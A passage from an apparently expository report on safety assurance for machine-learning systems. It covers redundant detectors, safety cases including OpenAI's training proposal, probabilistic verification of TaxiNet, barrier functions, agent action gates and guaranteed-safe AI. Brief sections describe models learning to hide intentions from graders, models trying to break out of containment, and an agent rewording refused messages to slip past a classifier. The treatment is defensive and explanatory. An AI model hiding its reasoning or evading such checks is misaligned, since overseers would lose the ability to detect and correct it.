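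Their design has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, and a module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train continues only if all three modules agree that the track is clear, so all six channels have to miss the same obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% and that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day. If the misses are independent, the hazard occurs

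(2/24) × 0.04⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour

which is about 290 times below the limit. But if all six channels share a tenth of their misses, the rate is at least (2/24) × 0.004, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 3,000 times above it. To stay within the limit, the shared cause may account for only about 1 in 33,000 of each channel's misses.

To address this problem, Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect when fog or snow has spoiled its images and to stop the train. They also propose a test that identifies the pixels each channel relied on and checks whether the two sets are statistically independent. This test is a doubtful substitute for counting joint misses. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test could reject a good pair, and passing it would not prove that the channels miss different obstacles. A direct test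 would require about 2.5 million obstacles with no joint misses.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the European railway standard EN 50129 gives credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults. They would therefore certify the detector under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that lets engineers count errors from imperfect training among the possible failures.

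### Putting a learned component into the calculation

Kaindl and Kramer want engineers to estimate error probabilities for learned components and pass them on to the hazard analysis. This would be more demanding than current practice for ordinary software. Their proposal has three steps:

1. Prepare the data and train the network.
2. Measure its errors in controlled experiments, and calculate an upper bound on its true error rate.
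3. If the bound is too high, add training data, especially difficult cases, and repeat.

The bound they have in mind is a generalisation bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every network h that the training procedure could produce:

true error(h) ≤ training error(h) + f(H, D, δ)

Here H is the set of possible networks, D is the training data, and the last term allows for the chance that a network fits its training examples better than new ones. Engineers would enter the result in the fault tree, along with the probability that the computer running the network fails.

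The weak point is that the bound can be far too high. Kaindl and Kramer report that for deep networks the bounds of the time were orders of magnitude above the measured error, though they ranked networks in roughly the right order. If a detector misses 1% of obstacles and the bound is a hundred times higher, engineers must enter a miss rate of 100% in the fault tree. Bounds from fresh test data, like those in the zero-failure rule, are far tighter. Kaindl and Kramer also recognise a problem with the third step. When engineers add hand-picked difficult cases, they change the distribution of the training data, so the assumption behind the bound may no longer hold.

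Kaindl and Kramer's other suggestion is more useful. Engineers would define an applicability domain in which error rates must stay below stated thresholds, and the network would abstain outside it. They compare this to hardware, whose failure rate varies with temperature. A detector could have one failure rate for Californian highways and another for old Italian cities.

The National Academies committee explains why such a boundary is hard to enforce. A car that may drive only in good weather needs a way to recognise bad weather, and a learned component used for this also makes mistakes. Fog may then cause the detector to miss a pedestrian and the weather check to miss the fog, which makes it another shared cause of failure.

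Recognising unfamiliar objects is no easier. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may treat a new kind of vehicle as a familiar one if the two differ only in features it has not learned. Engineers can test for this with objects they held back from training, but they cannot establish before release that these resemble the unfamiliar objects the network will meet in use. The network may also have learned the wrong features. The committee mentions a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background.

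The committee holds that a system with learned components should act on its uncertainty, whereas traditional safety engineering tries to remove it. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and look again from closer up. This requires components that output calibrated probabilities.

The committee attributes the gap between learned components and safety-critical standards to statistical assumptions that discount rare events. It proposes dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, setting a required accuracy for each according to the possible harm, and having a separate team collect the test data. A detector's successes by day could then no longer mask its failures at night. But engineers would have to repeat the test of 1,497 obstacles in every scenario, which would take about 1.5 million obstacles for 1,000 scenarios.

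### The structure of a safety case

A regulator who has to approve the brake needs to see how all these pieces fit together. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal beginnings of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as equivalent to posing no unacceptable risk, so a system can be acceptably safe and still carry some risk.

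The argument starts with one claim about the whole system and breaks it down into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them directly. For a brake with two detectors, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe on city streets in daylight. Part of the argument could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have found all the serious hazards | Hazard analysis and accident records | A hazard that nobody considered |
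| Each detector misses at most 1% of obstacles | Tests on new pictures | Pictures in use that differ from those in the test |
| The detectors share at most 19% of their misses | Tests of both detectors on the same obstacles | A shared weakness that is rare in the test |
| The car recognises when it has left its operating conditions | Tests in fog, rain and darkness | Bad weather that the check does not recognise |

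The claims have to be precise enough to test. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023) gives an example requirement that, in any sequence of N images, a system must detect each pedestrian within the critical range often and accurately enough to avoid collisions. The system can therefore miss a pedestrian in one image if it detects her in the next. Engineers still have to decide how large N can be and which measurements would establish that the system meets the requirement.

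### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI applied the idea to its own training runs in a post titled "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". The post followed several security incidents involving AI agents, including the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results, and not the model's later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

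There are three kinds of technical safeguards. Alignment training should keep the model from misbehaving, for instance by not rewarding it when it cheats on a task. Containment should keep it inside an isolated computing environment, which OpenAI would test by having models try to break out. Monitoring should detect dangerous actions as they happen and pause the run before they cause harm.

In a fault tree, harm would require all three safeguards to fail, so it again matters whether a single cause could make them fail together. One of the guidelines removes such a cause. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. If the automated grader that assigns rewards could also read this reasoning, the model might learn to leave out its bad intentions. It would then appear better aligned, and the monitor would have less to detect. OpenAI therefore recommends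 hiding the reasoning from automated graders.

Under other guidelines reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

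The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the proposal is far better than existing practice but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt to cause harm as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is sound engineering because the attempt is itself a failure of alignment, and omitting it would overstate the reliability of alignment as a safeguard.

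By November, OpenAI had moved beyond the proposal. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company reports that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It has also invited outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

- Training did not encourage the model to work against its developers.
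- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- The reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable.

The earlier claims depend partly on the last one, because clean test results and a clean record inside the company would be much weaker evidence if the model could hide its reasoning.

### Whether the numbers are false precision

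*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines the rules AI companies, mainly Anthropic, use to decide whether a model is safe enough. Among other criticisms, Kasirzadeh argues that specific numerical thresholds lack a rigorous justification. This criticism applies to learned components more widely. Gleirscher and colleagues give their final hazard rate to four significant figures, but it could be wrong by a factor of about a million if the channels share a tenth of their misses.

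Someone who approves a system without stating an acceptable failure rate is still judging that its failures are rare enough. For example, approving a brake with two detectors because it "has redundancy" assumes that joint misses are rare enough. If the approver doesn't state how rare, nobody can dispute or test that rate.

Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* suggests carrying the uncertainty of each measurement through the whole safety argument. Suppose engineers test each of the two detectors on its own set of 1,000 obstacles, and each detector misses 10. The measured miss rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.7% with 95% confidence. The separate tests reveal nothing about shared misses, so suppose experts place the shared part between 5% and 40%. The pair then misses this many obstacles per 100,000 approaches:

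| Miss rate of each detector | 5% shared | 10% shared | 40% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 1.7% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

With a limit of 2, the engineers cannot yet claim that the pair is safe enough, and a single figure of 1.1 would have hidden this. The objection is therefore right about single figures, but the engineers can also use the table to decide what to do next. The pair passes at either miss rate if the shared part is 10% or less, and fails at both if it is 40%. Testing each detector separately for longer would not show whether the pair is safe enough, so they should run both on the same obstacles and count the joint misses.

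## From a verified component to a safe system

Successive pictures can share misses just as two detectors can. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second, and the car overlooks an obstacle only if the detector misses it in five frames in a row. The detector misses 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion

But a pedestrian in dark clothes looks much the same a tenth of a second later. If another miss follows each miss with probability 0.9, the chance is

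0.01 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66%

which is about 66 million times as high. The detector misses 1% of frames in both cases, so a test that only counts missed frames cannot tell them apart.

A system can also fail when each component meets its own specification. Suppose the detector reports every obstacle within five frames of its coming into view, and the controller stops the car within 38 metres of a report. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 10 metres in five frames. If a pedestrian comes into view 45 metres ahead, the report may arrive with only 35 metres left, and the car may hit her.

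Conversely, a mistake by one component need not endanger the system. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) describes an emergency-braking system in which some of the network's misclassifications were harmless, but one, in an unusual scene, was hazardous. An engineer looking only at the network would have counted them all simply as mistakes.

### Properties over time

A property of a whole system usually concerns a run, meaning a sequence of states, instead of a single input and output. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on" (another notation for □), and F means "at some moment from now on". The brake's specification becomes

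G (distance > 1 metre)

while the car is moving. Operators can also carry time limits. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, give the example of a car that must stop within five seconds whenever it observes a pedestrian:

G (pedestrian ⇒ F[0,5] speed = 0)

Each run either satisfies such a formula or violates it. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds limits on the probability that a run satisfies it. For example, P≤0.001 [F≤50 overlooked] requires the probability that the car overlooks the obstacle within 50 frames to be at most 0.1%. Engineers can also write P=? and have a program calculate the probability.

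The program that does this is a probabilistic model checker, and the simplest model it handles is a Markov chain. This is a list of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state s to each state s′, whatever happened before. The checker works backwards from the failure. If x_k(s) is the probability of failing within k steps from state s, then

x_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x_{k−1}(s′), summed over all next states s′

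where x is always 1 in the failure state and x₀ is 0 everywhere else. In the five-frame example, the state is the number of misses in a row so far:

| Misses in a row so far | Frames left | Probability of overlooking the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561 |
| None (before the first frame) | 5 | 0.01 × 0.6561 = 0.0066 |

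The same method works for questions that are hard to answer directly. Suppose the obstacle stays in view for 50 frames and the specification forbids five misses in a row. To keep the overall miss rate at 1%, about 0.1% of detected frames must be followed by a miss. The probability of a violation is then about 3.6%, compared with about 5 in a billion if misses were independent.

If engineers know only a range for each transition probability, the checker can use the least favourable values. If the first-frame miss rate is between 0.8% and 1.2%, and the chance that another miss follows is between 88% and 92%, the probability of missing five frames in a row is between 0.48% and 0.86%.

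### Contracts

A contract states the assumptions a component makes about its inputs and what the component guarantees when they hold. To combine two contracts, engineers check that one component's guarantee implies the other's assumption. In the braking failure above, the controller needed a report at least 38 metres before the obstacle, and the detector's specification did not guarantee one. If the detector's contract guaranteed a report by that distance, it would satisfy the controller's assumption, and engineers could verify the controller without analysing the network.

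When guarantees hold only with some probability, the bounds on failure add up. Suppose the detector breaks its contract in at most 0.66% of approaches and the controller in at most 0.01%. If the system can fail only when at least one of them breaks its contract, it fails in at most 0.67% of approaches, whether or not their failures are independent. If the detector's contract assumes daylight and 2% of approaches take place in the dark, the bound rises to 2.67%. The chances that the bounds themselves are wrong add in the same way, so two bounds that each hold with 95% confidence both hold with at least 90% confidence.

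This rule is safe but can be very loose. If a contract allows 1% of frames to fail and an approach lasts 50 frames, the rule allows a failure in up to half of all approaches. It is much better to write the contract for the whole approach and measure the failure rate per approach directly. Similarly, if two redundant detectors may each miss 1% of obstacles, their contracts guarantee only that at most 1% of obstacles are missed by both, unless a further contract limits the misses they share.

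### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system shows how this analysis works with a real network. A camera on an aircraft photographs the taxiway, and a 24-layer network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

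In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates instead of trying to prove anything about the network. They divided the distance from the line into five ranges and the heading into three, then ran the network on 11,108 labelled pictures supplied by Boeing. Of the 7,035 pictures in which the aircraft was heading straight, the network classified 67.5% correctly, 30.4% as heading left and 2.1% as heading right. They used these percentages as transition probabilities in a Markov chain that also included simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement. The size of the table depends only on the number of possible estimates, so the method works for a network of any size.

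The table also shows why the network's average accuracy is not enough. The network identified the position correctly in 62% of all pictures, but its accuracy fell from 84% near the centre line to 37% on the left and 25% on the far left. An early mistake can therefore take the aircraft to a place where further mistakes are more likely.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects suspicious pictures. They had used 5,554 other pictures to find patterns of activity inside the network that accompanied large errors. When a picture matches one of these patterns, the guard rejects it and takes another picture. The system aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 17.9% of the pictures, and accuracy on the rest rose to 66% for position and 76% for heading.

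The published rates are enough to follow the first few moves by hand. Even when the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, the controller wrongly turns it left with a probability of 12% and right with a probability of 27%. After three moves, the probabilities of failure are:

| Failure | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
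| The aircraft turns too far | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard more than halves both risks, although it raises position accuracy by only about three percentage points. Neither version is close to safe enough for an airport, but the model is much cruder than a real aircraft.

The measured rates are uncertain. The program FACT uses the number of pictures behind each rate to compute a confidence interval for the probability of failure. It could not finish within two hours for horizons beyond N = 4, which allows three moves, whereas the ordinary model checker PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for N = 30. To reach even N = 4, Păsăreanu and colleagues removed every transition that never occurred in the data. For example, the network mistook none of the 398 far-left pictures for the right-hand side, but by the zero-failure rule the true rate could still be 0.75%. In the one case they could check both ways,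 restoring these transitions made very little difference.

The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The pictures are independent draws from the conditions of use, and those conditions never change.
- Errors in position and heading are independent of each other.
- The chance of an error depends only on the aircraft's current position and heading, not on earlier errors.

The last assumption raises the problem of the five frames again. In fog, the network may make the same mistake repeatedly, and the guard may likewise reject many pictures in a row. If rejections were independent, ten in a row would happen about 3 times in 100 million, but fog could spoil all ten pictures.

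### What changes after dark

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured how much the lighting matters. They split the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones and built a separate table for each. The network's accuracy for heading was 91% in bright light and 54% in the dark. They then calculated the probability of failure over two stretches of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90% and otherwise starts in the worst possible position:

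| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All pictures pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model treats each picture as bright or dark at random, although lighting barely changes between frames. Its estimate of 30.7% is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a night. An airport could remove most of the risk by allowing the system to operate only in bright light, provided that the system could recognise when it was getting dark.

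Watson and colleagues also give a rule for passing a guarantee from one stretch to the next. Suppose that for every starting distribution satisfying a condition φ, a stretch fails with probability at most ε, and that φ still holds for the runs that survive it. Then k stretches fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The rule does not assume that failures are independent, though it has the same form as the formula for independent failures. Each stretch's limit already covers every situation in which the previous stretch could have left the aircraft. The rule also works for several kinds of stretch in any order, so engineers need not know when it will get dark. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, Watson and colleagues prove a limit of ε = 30.6% per stretch, which allows a failure probability of 97% after ten stretches. For bright stretches alone they prove a limit of 1% per stretch,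 which still allows 63% after a hundred. The true probabilities may be lower, because the rule does not give the tightest possible limit.

Peper and colleagues carry the uncertainty of the measured rates through the whole calculation. They replace each rate with a confidence interval, and the model checker then finds the lowest probability of safety that any values within the intervals allow. The result has the same nested form as a guarantee from sampling:

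Pr_data( Pr_run(the run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − α

The published algorithm divides the permitted error α among the possible estimates in each state but not among the states, so a strict claim about all states at once would need wider intervals.

Peper and colleagues also check whether the model still applies in a new environment. Engineers collect new pictures there and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. Intervals measured in bright light would almost certainly fail this check in the dark. Wider intervals fit more environments, but they also lower the proven probability of safety. To get one figure for the whole system, Peper and colleagues recommend the median over all states because some states have too little data. However, the median can be high even when the fit is poor in almost half the states, which could include those next to the edge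 of the taxiway. The lowest figure is the right one for a safety claim, even though it requires more data.

### A monitor and a simple fallback

Engineers can sometimes keep a system safe without proving or even measuring anything about its network. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues remove the network from TaxiNet and calculate which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. The resulting condition is the weakest possible assumption, meaning that it excludes only sequences that could lead to a failure, so the estimates don't have to be right. For example, when the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and heading further right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable because all three make the controller turn left.

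The condition can serve as a contract for testing the network or as a monitor that checks its estimates during operation. For a network with 303 possible estimates, the model of the controller and aircraft has 92,709 states, while the monitor has only 301. PRISM confirmed that the monitored model never breaks either safety rule. But the probability that the monitor has to intervene approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps moving, so the system needs a safe fallback.

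This guarantee assumes that the aircraft starts from a known position and always moves exactly as commanded, which in effect lets the monitor work out the true position from past commands. A real aircraft drifts in the wind and skids on wet ground, and after enough drift the monitor could approve a dangerous estimate.

The more common arrangement, called run-time assurance, has three parts: an advanced controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The switch must hand over while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. For a car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is

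20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres

With 2 metres added for a delay of a tenth of a second and 1 metre for clearance, the switch has to act when a stationary obstacle is about 36 metres away. The car will then stop in time even if the network is wrong about everything.

That conclusion relies on the simple controller, the switch, the distance measurement and the braking figure. On ice that allows a deceleration of only 1.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 133 metres to stop. The distance should come from radar or another independent sensor, because a switch that relies on the same camera will miss the same pedestrians. *Science of Safe AI* notes that monitors are limited by the lack of ground truth while a system is running. The system also needs a safe fallback. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and although a car usually can, stopping on a motorway creates a new hazard.

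### Barrier functions and learned certificates

A barrier function proves that a system can never cross from safe states into unsafe ones. It assigns a number B(s) to every state s and has to meet three conditions:

1. B is zero or less in every starting state.
2. B is above zero in every unsafe state.
3. Whenever B is zero or less, the system's next move keeps it there.

The system then starts in the region where B is at or below zero and can never leave it, so we know without simulating any runs that it never reaches an unsafe state.

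For the brake, let d be the distance to a stationary obstacle, v the speed and b the braking deceleration. A suitable function is

B(d, v) = v²/(2b) + 1 − d

which is the stopping distance plus one metre, minus the distance available. It is above zero whenever the moving car is within one metre of the obstacle. Suppose the car brakes as soon as B reaches zero. The speed then falls at rate b and the distance falls at rate v, so B changes at the rate

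v(−b)/b + v = 0

B therefore stays at zero until the car stops, one metre from the obstacle.

For more complicated systems, people may be unable to find a barrier by hand, but engineers can train a network to act as B. A verifier looks for a state that violates one of the conditions, and the engineers add that state to the training data and retrain. They repeat this until the verifier proves that no such state exists. They don't have to trust the training procedure, because a bad barrier fails the check, but they do have to trust the verifier, the model of how the system moves, and the choice of starting and unsafe states. A barrier that is a network can also be hard to check, for the same reasons that it is hard to prove anything else about a network, and if the controller is a network too, the check has to cover both.

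Certificates can also limit a probability. Suppose B is never negative, equals 1 at the failure, and rises on average by at most c per step from any other state. The probability of failure within n steps is then at most

B₀ + cn

where B₀ is the average value at the start. In the example with repeated misses, let B be 0 after a detected frame and 0.9^(5−i) after i misses in a row. After a miss, the average value in the next frame is exactly the current one. After a detected frame it rises by about 0.00066. Since B₀ is 0.0066 after the first frame, the bound for all 50 frames is

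0.0066 + 49 × 0.00066 ≈ 3.9%

which is close to the exact 3.6%. A checker only has to confirm a handful of sums to accept this bound, however the certificate was found.

### Outputs that carry their own proof

A barrier function covers a system's behaviour from every permitted starting state. A self-proving model, an idea due to Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum, instead gives a separate proof for each answer. The model returns an answer y to a question x and then tries to convince a simple verification program V that y is right, possibly over several rounds of questions. The definition has two parts:

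- For every x, and whatever the model does, V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.
- For questions drawn from a distribution D, the model gives a right answer and convinces V with probability at least β.

The first is a property of V alone, so it protects the user even from a badly trained or deceptive model. The second is an average over D that measures how useful the model is.

Amit and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, which they trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18. The proof consists of the multipliers 4 and −5, because

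4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, so it cannot be larger than 18. V confirms this sum and checks that 18 divides both numbers, and neither check depends on how the model found the answer.

Users still have to trust V and its specification, and they need a fallback for questions where V does not accept the model's proof. The larger limitation is that someone must be able to define a right answer. A route planner could prove that its path stays two metres from every obstacle on a map, but the objection from perception still applies, because no verifier can confirm from pixels alone that the map includes every pedestrian.

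### Checking an agent's actions against rules

The same approach can limit what an AI agent does with its tools. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file. Developers can place a gate between the model and its tools, and let the gate compare each proposed action with rules written in logic. One such rule might be

G (delete(x) ⇒ O backup(x))

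where O means "at some earlier moment". The gate keeps a record of past actions and refuses to delete any file without a backup. It does not have to understand the model's reasons, so a persuasive explanation cannot change its decision.

AgentSpec is a rule language published in 2025 by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. Wang and colleagues reported that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code. The remaining cases show that a system can enforce its rules perfectly and still allow a harmful action that the rules do not cover.

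The gate works only if every action passes through it and the description it checks matches what the action does. "Run this script" could describe almost any action, and no program can determine for every possible script whether it will ever delete a file. The gate therefore has to refuse scripts it cannot analyse, or the system has to run them where they can do no damage and check each operation as it happens.

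The terms in a rule matter as much as its logic. Whether a file has a backup is a fact the gate can look up. A rule against sending confidential information is harder to enforce because it requires a judgment about what counts as confidential. If a classifier makes that judgment and misses 1% of confidential files, the gate will let through about 10 of every 1,000 confidential files the agent tries to send. An agent that rewords a refused message until the classifier accepts it is in effect an attacker, so the 1% miss rate no longer applies.

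## Whether guarantees can extend to general-purpose AI

The rules in an agent's gate refer to actions, such as deleting a file. A general-purpose AI system can also do harm through actions that look harmless, for instance by ordering a DNA sequence that turns out to encode a pathogen. To forbid the harm itself, engineers have to specify what may happen in the world after the system acts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components for this:

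- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings,
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Under their definition, the specification can be a logical formula and the guarantee a bound on a probability. The limit on that probability should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few.

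### The formal definition

Let S be the possible states of the world, A the actions and O the observations. A policy π chooses each action, possibly at random, on the basis of past observations and actions. If Π is the set of policies and M the set of world models, the other parts are three functions:

m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

ψ: Π × M → [0, 1]

V: Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1])

Here Δ(O × S) contains every probability distribution over the next observation and state, and 𝒫 means that the function returns a set. The world model m returns a set of distributions for each state and action. Engineers can include several distributions in the set when they don't know the exact probabilities, or just one when they do. The specification ψ gives each policy a score, such as its probability of avoiding harm. The verifier V returns a set of possible values for that score, and the system qualifies if this set is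 permissible.

The example with five missed frames fits this form. Suppose the world model includes the camera and detector, and allows only miss rates within the ranges from that example. Let ψ be the lowest probability, across those rates, that the car notices the obstacle within five frames. Then ψ is 99.14%, so the brake qualifies if society requires 99% but not if it requires 99.9%.

The formal definition is very permissive. V may merely estimate the score, so nothing in the formula requires the true score to lie in the set that V returns. If every set counts as permissible, every system qualifies. There also seems to be a slip in the condition for verifiers that refine their answers over time, because it makes the set of possible scores grow when it should shrink. The strength of a guarantee depends on the quality of the three parts, which Dalrymple and colleagues grade on separate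 scales:

| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | A panel of human judges (1) | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties (3) | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts (7) |
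| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests (1) | Automated search that also examines the system's internal states (5) | A sound bound on the probability of failure (9), with a proof that people can read (10) |

They think a strong guarantee requires a verifier of at least level 8. At that level, engineers can stop a search after a finite time and calculate how much of the state space remains unexamined. The parts also limit one another. A level 10 proof based on a level 1 simulator shows only how the system behaves in the simulator, which may not match the world.

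Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot replace such a model. Experts examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An example from Dalrymple and colleagues also shows how easily people overrate test results. They write that if a car drives a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. The zero-failure rule supports that limit with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the limit is three failures per million miles.

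### What became of the plan

Dalrymple led an attempt to put the idea into practice at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Safeguarded AI*, the web page of the £59m programme, records several changes of course. Under its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which would release an output only after verifying it.

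ARIA planned to give £18m to one non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part of this workflow, but cancelled the plan in 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He expected many of the necessary capabilities to appear soon without ARIA's money, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the award.

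ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical systems such as power grids. It explained that progress in frontier AI had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The gatekeeper was meant to be a safer alternative to a general chat interface, but it offers little protection against people who can use an equally dangerous model through such an interface.

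*Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's new thesis for the programme, published in May 2026, confirms both changes. The £18m now pays for tools that let many AI agents produce formally verified work. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann has also replaced Dalrymple as director, though he remains an adviser. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme ends in late 2027.

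ARIA has narrowed its goal from guaranteeing what an AI system does to mostly guaranteeing things that AI systems make, such as a firewall for the connections between power stations. A verified firewall is equally safe whether a person or an AI wrote it, but the proof does not limit what an AI does after writing it. ARIA does not claim to have tried the gatekeeper and found it technically impossible.

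### What has been proved about language models

Existing guarantees for language models concern their answers or internal calculations, not their effects on the world. Isha Chaudhary, Gagandeep Singh and colleagues certify models by sampling prompts from a defined distribution, such as questions preceded by random text or known jailbreaks, and calculating a confidence interval for the probability of an unacceptable answer. If none of 50 sampled prompts produces an unacceptable answer, a standard 95% interval runs from 0 to 7.1%. If five do, it runs from 3.3% to 21.8%.

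The method needs only the model's answers, so it works for models of any size. The family of prompts can also be far too large to test in full. But the bound depends on the person or program that labels the answers, and it does not cover prompts outside the family. In 2025 the group applied the method to conversations with several turns and certified that, under some distributions, the worst model's probability of catastrophic answers was at least 70%. As with the probabilistic proofs for ACAS Xu, it is easier to prove that a model fails a strict limit than that it meets one.

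*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves results about the weights of small transformers trained to return the largest number in a short list. The main example is a one-layer model with fewer than 10,000 weights, and its input is a list of four numbers with 64 possible values each. A program can calculate the model's exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists. This kind of proof requires no understanding of how the model works, but it is impossible for a real language model, because there are about 10^4,699 possible 1,000-word prompts drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

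A shorter proof has to rely on how the network works. In these transformers, the attention mechanism concentrates on the largest number and the rest of the network copies it to the output. If engineers can bound how much attention goes to the smaller numbers, they can prove a minimum accuracy without running the network on every list. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, and a more faithful understanding of the network gave tighter ones. The main obstacle was small, irregular errors in the weights. A compact proof has to assume the worst about each error, and these worst-case assumptions add up from one part of the network to the next. It is therefore doubtful that the method will work for models with billions of weights.

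*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural-network verifiers to prove that a circuit, a small part of a network that appears responsible for a behaviour, agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Researchers usually test circuits on examples, which leaves agreement on other inputs unproven. The paper's experiments are on image networks, so it does not yet provide a certificate for a language model. Proving that a circuit matches the network also does not show that the behaviour is safe.

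### No adequate model of the world

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) disputes the basis of the plan. A proof concerns symbols, so it applies to a physical system only as far as the symbols describe that system correctly. For serious threats, such as an engineered disease, the description would have to include human biology in great detail, along with measurements of its current state that nobody can make. Dickson concludes that people should expect guarantees only about rough approximations and over short periods. He argues that better AI would not soon change this, because data about the world is lacking as much as skill at proving theorems. He adds that a sceptical buyer who received a proof about a physical machine would still have to inspect the machine to confirm that it matches the proof.

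Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and have three replies. They would build uncertainty into the world model, so that a poor model yields a weaker guarantee and not a false one. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

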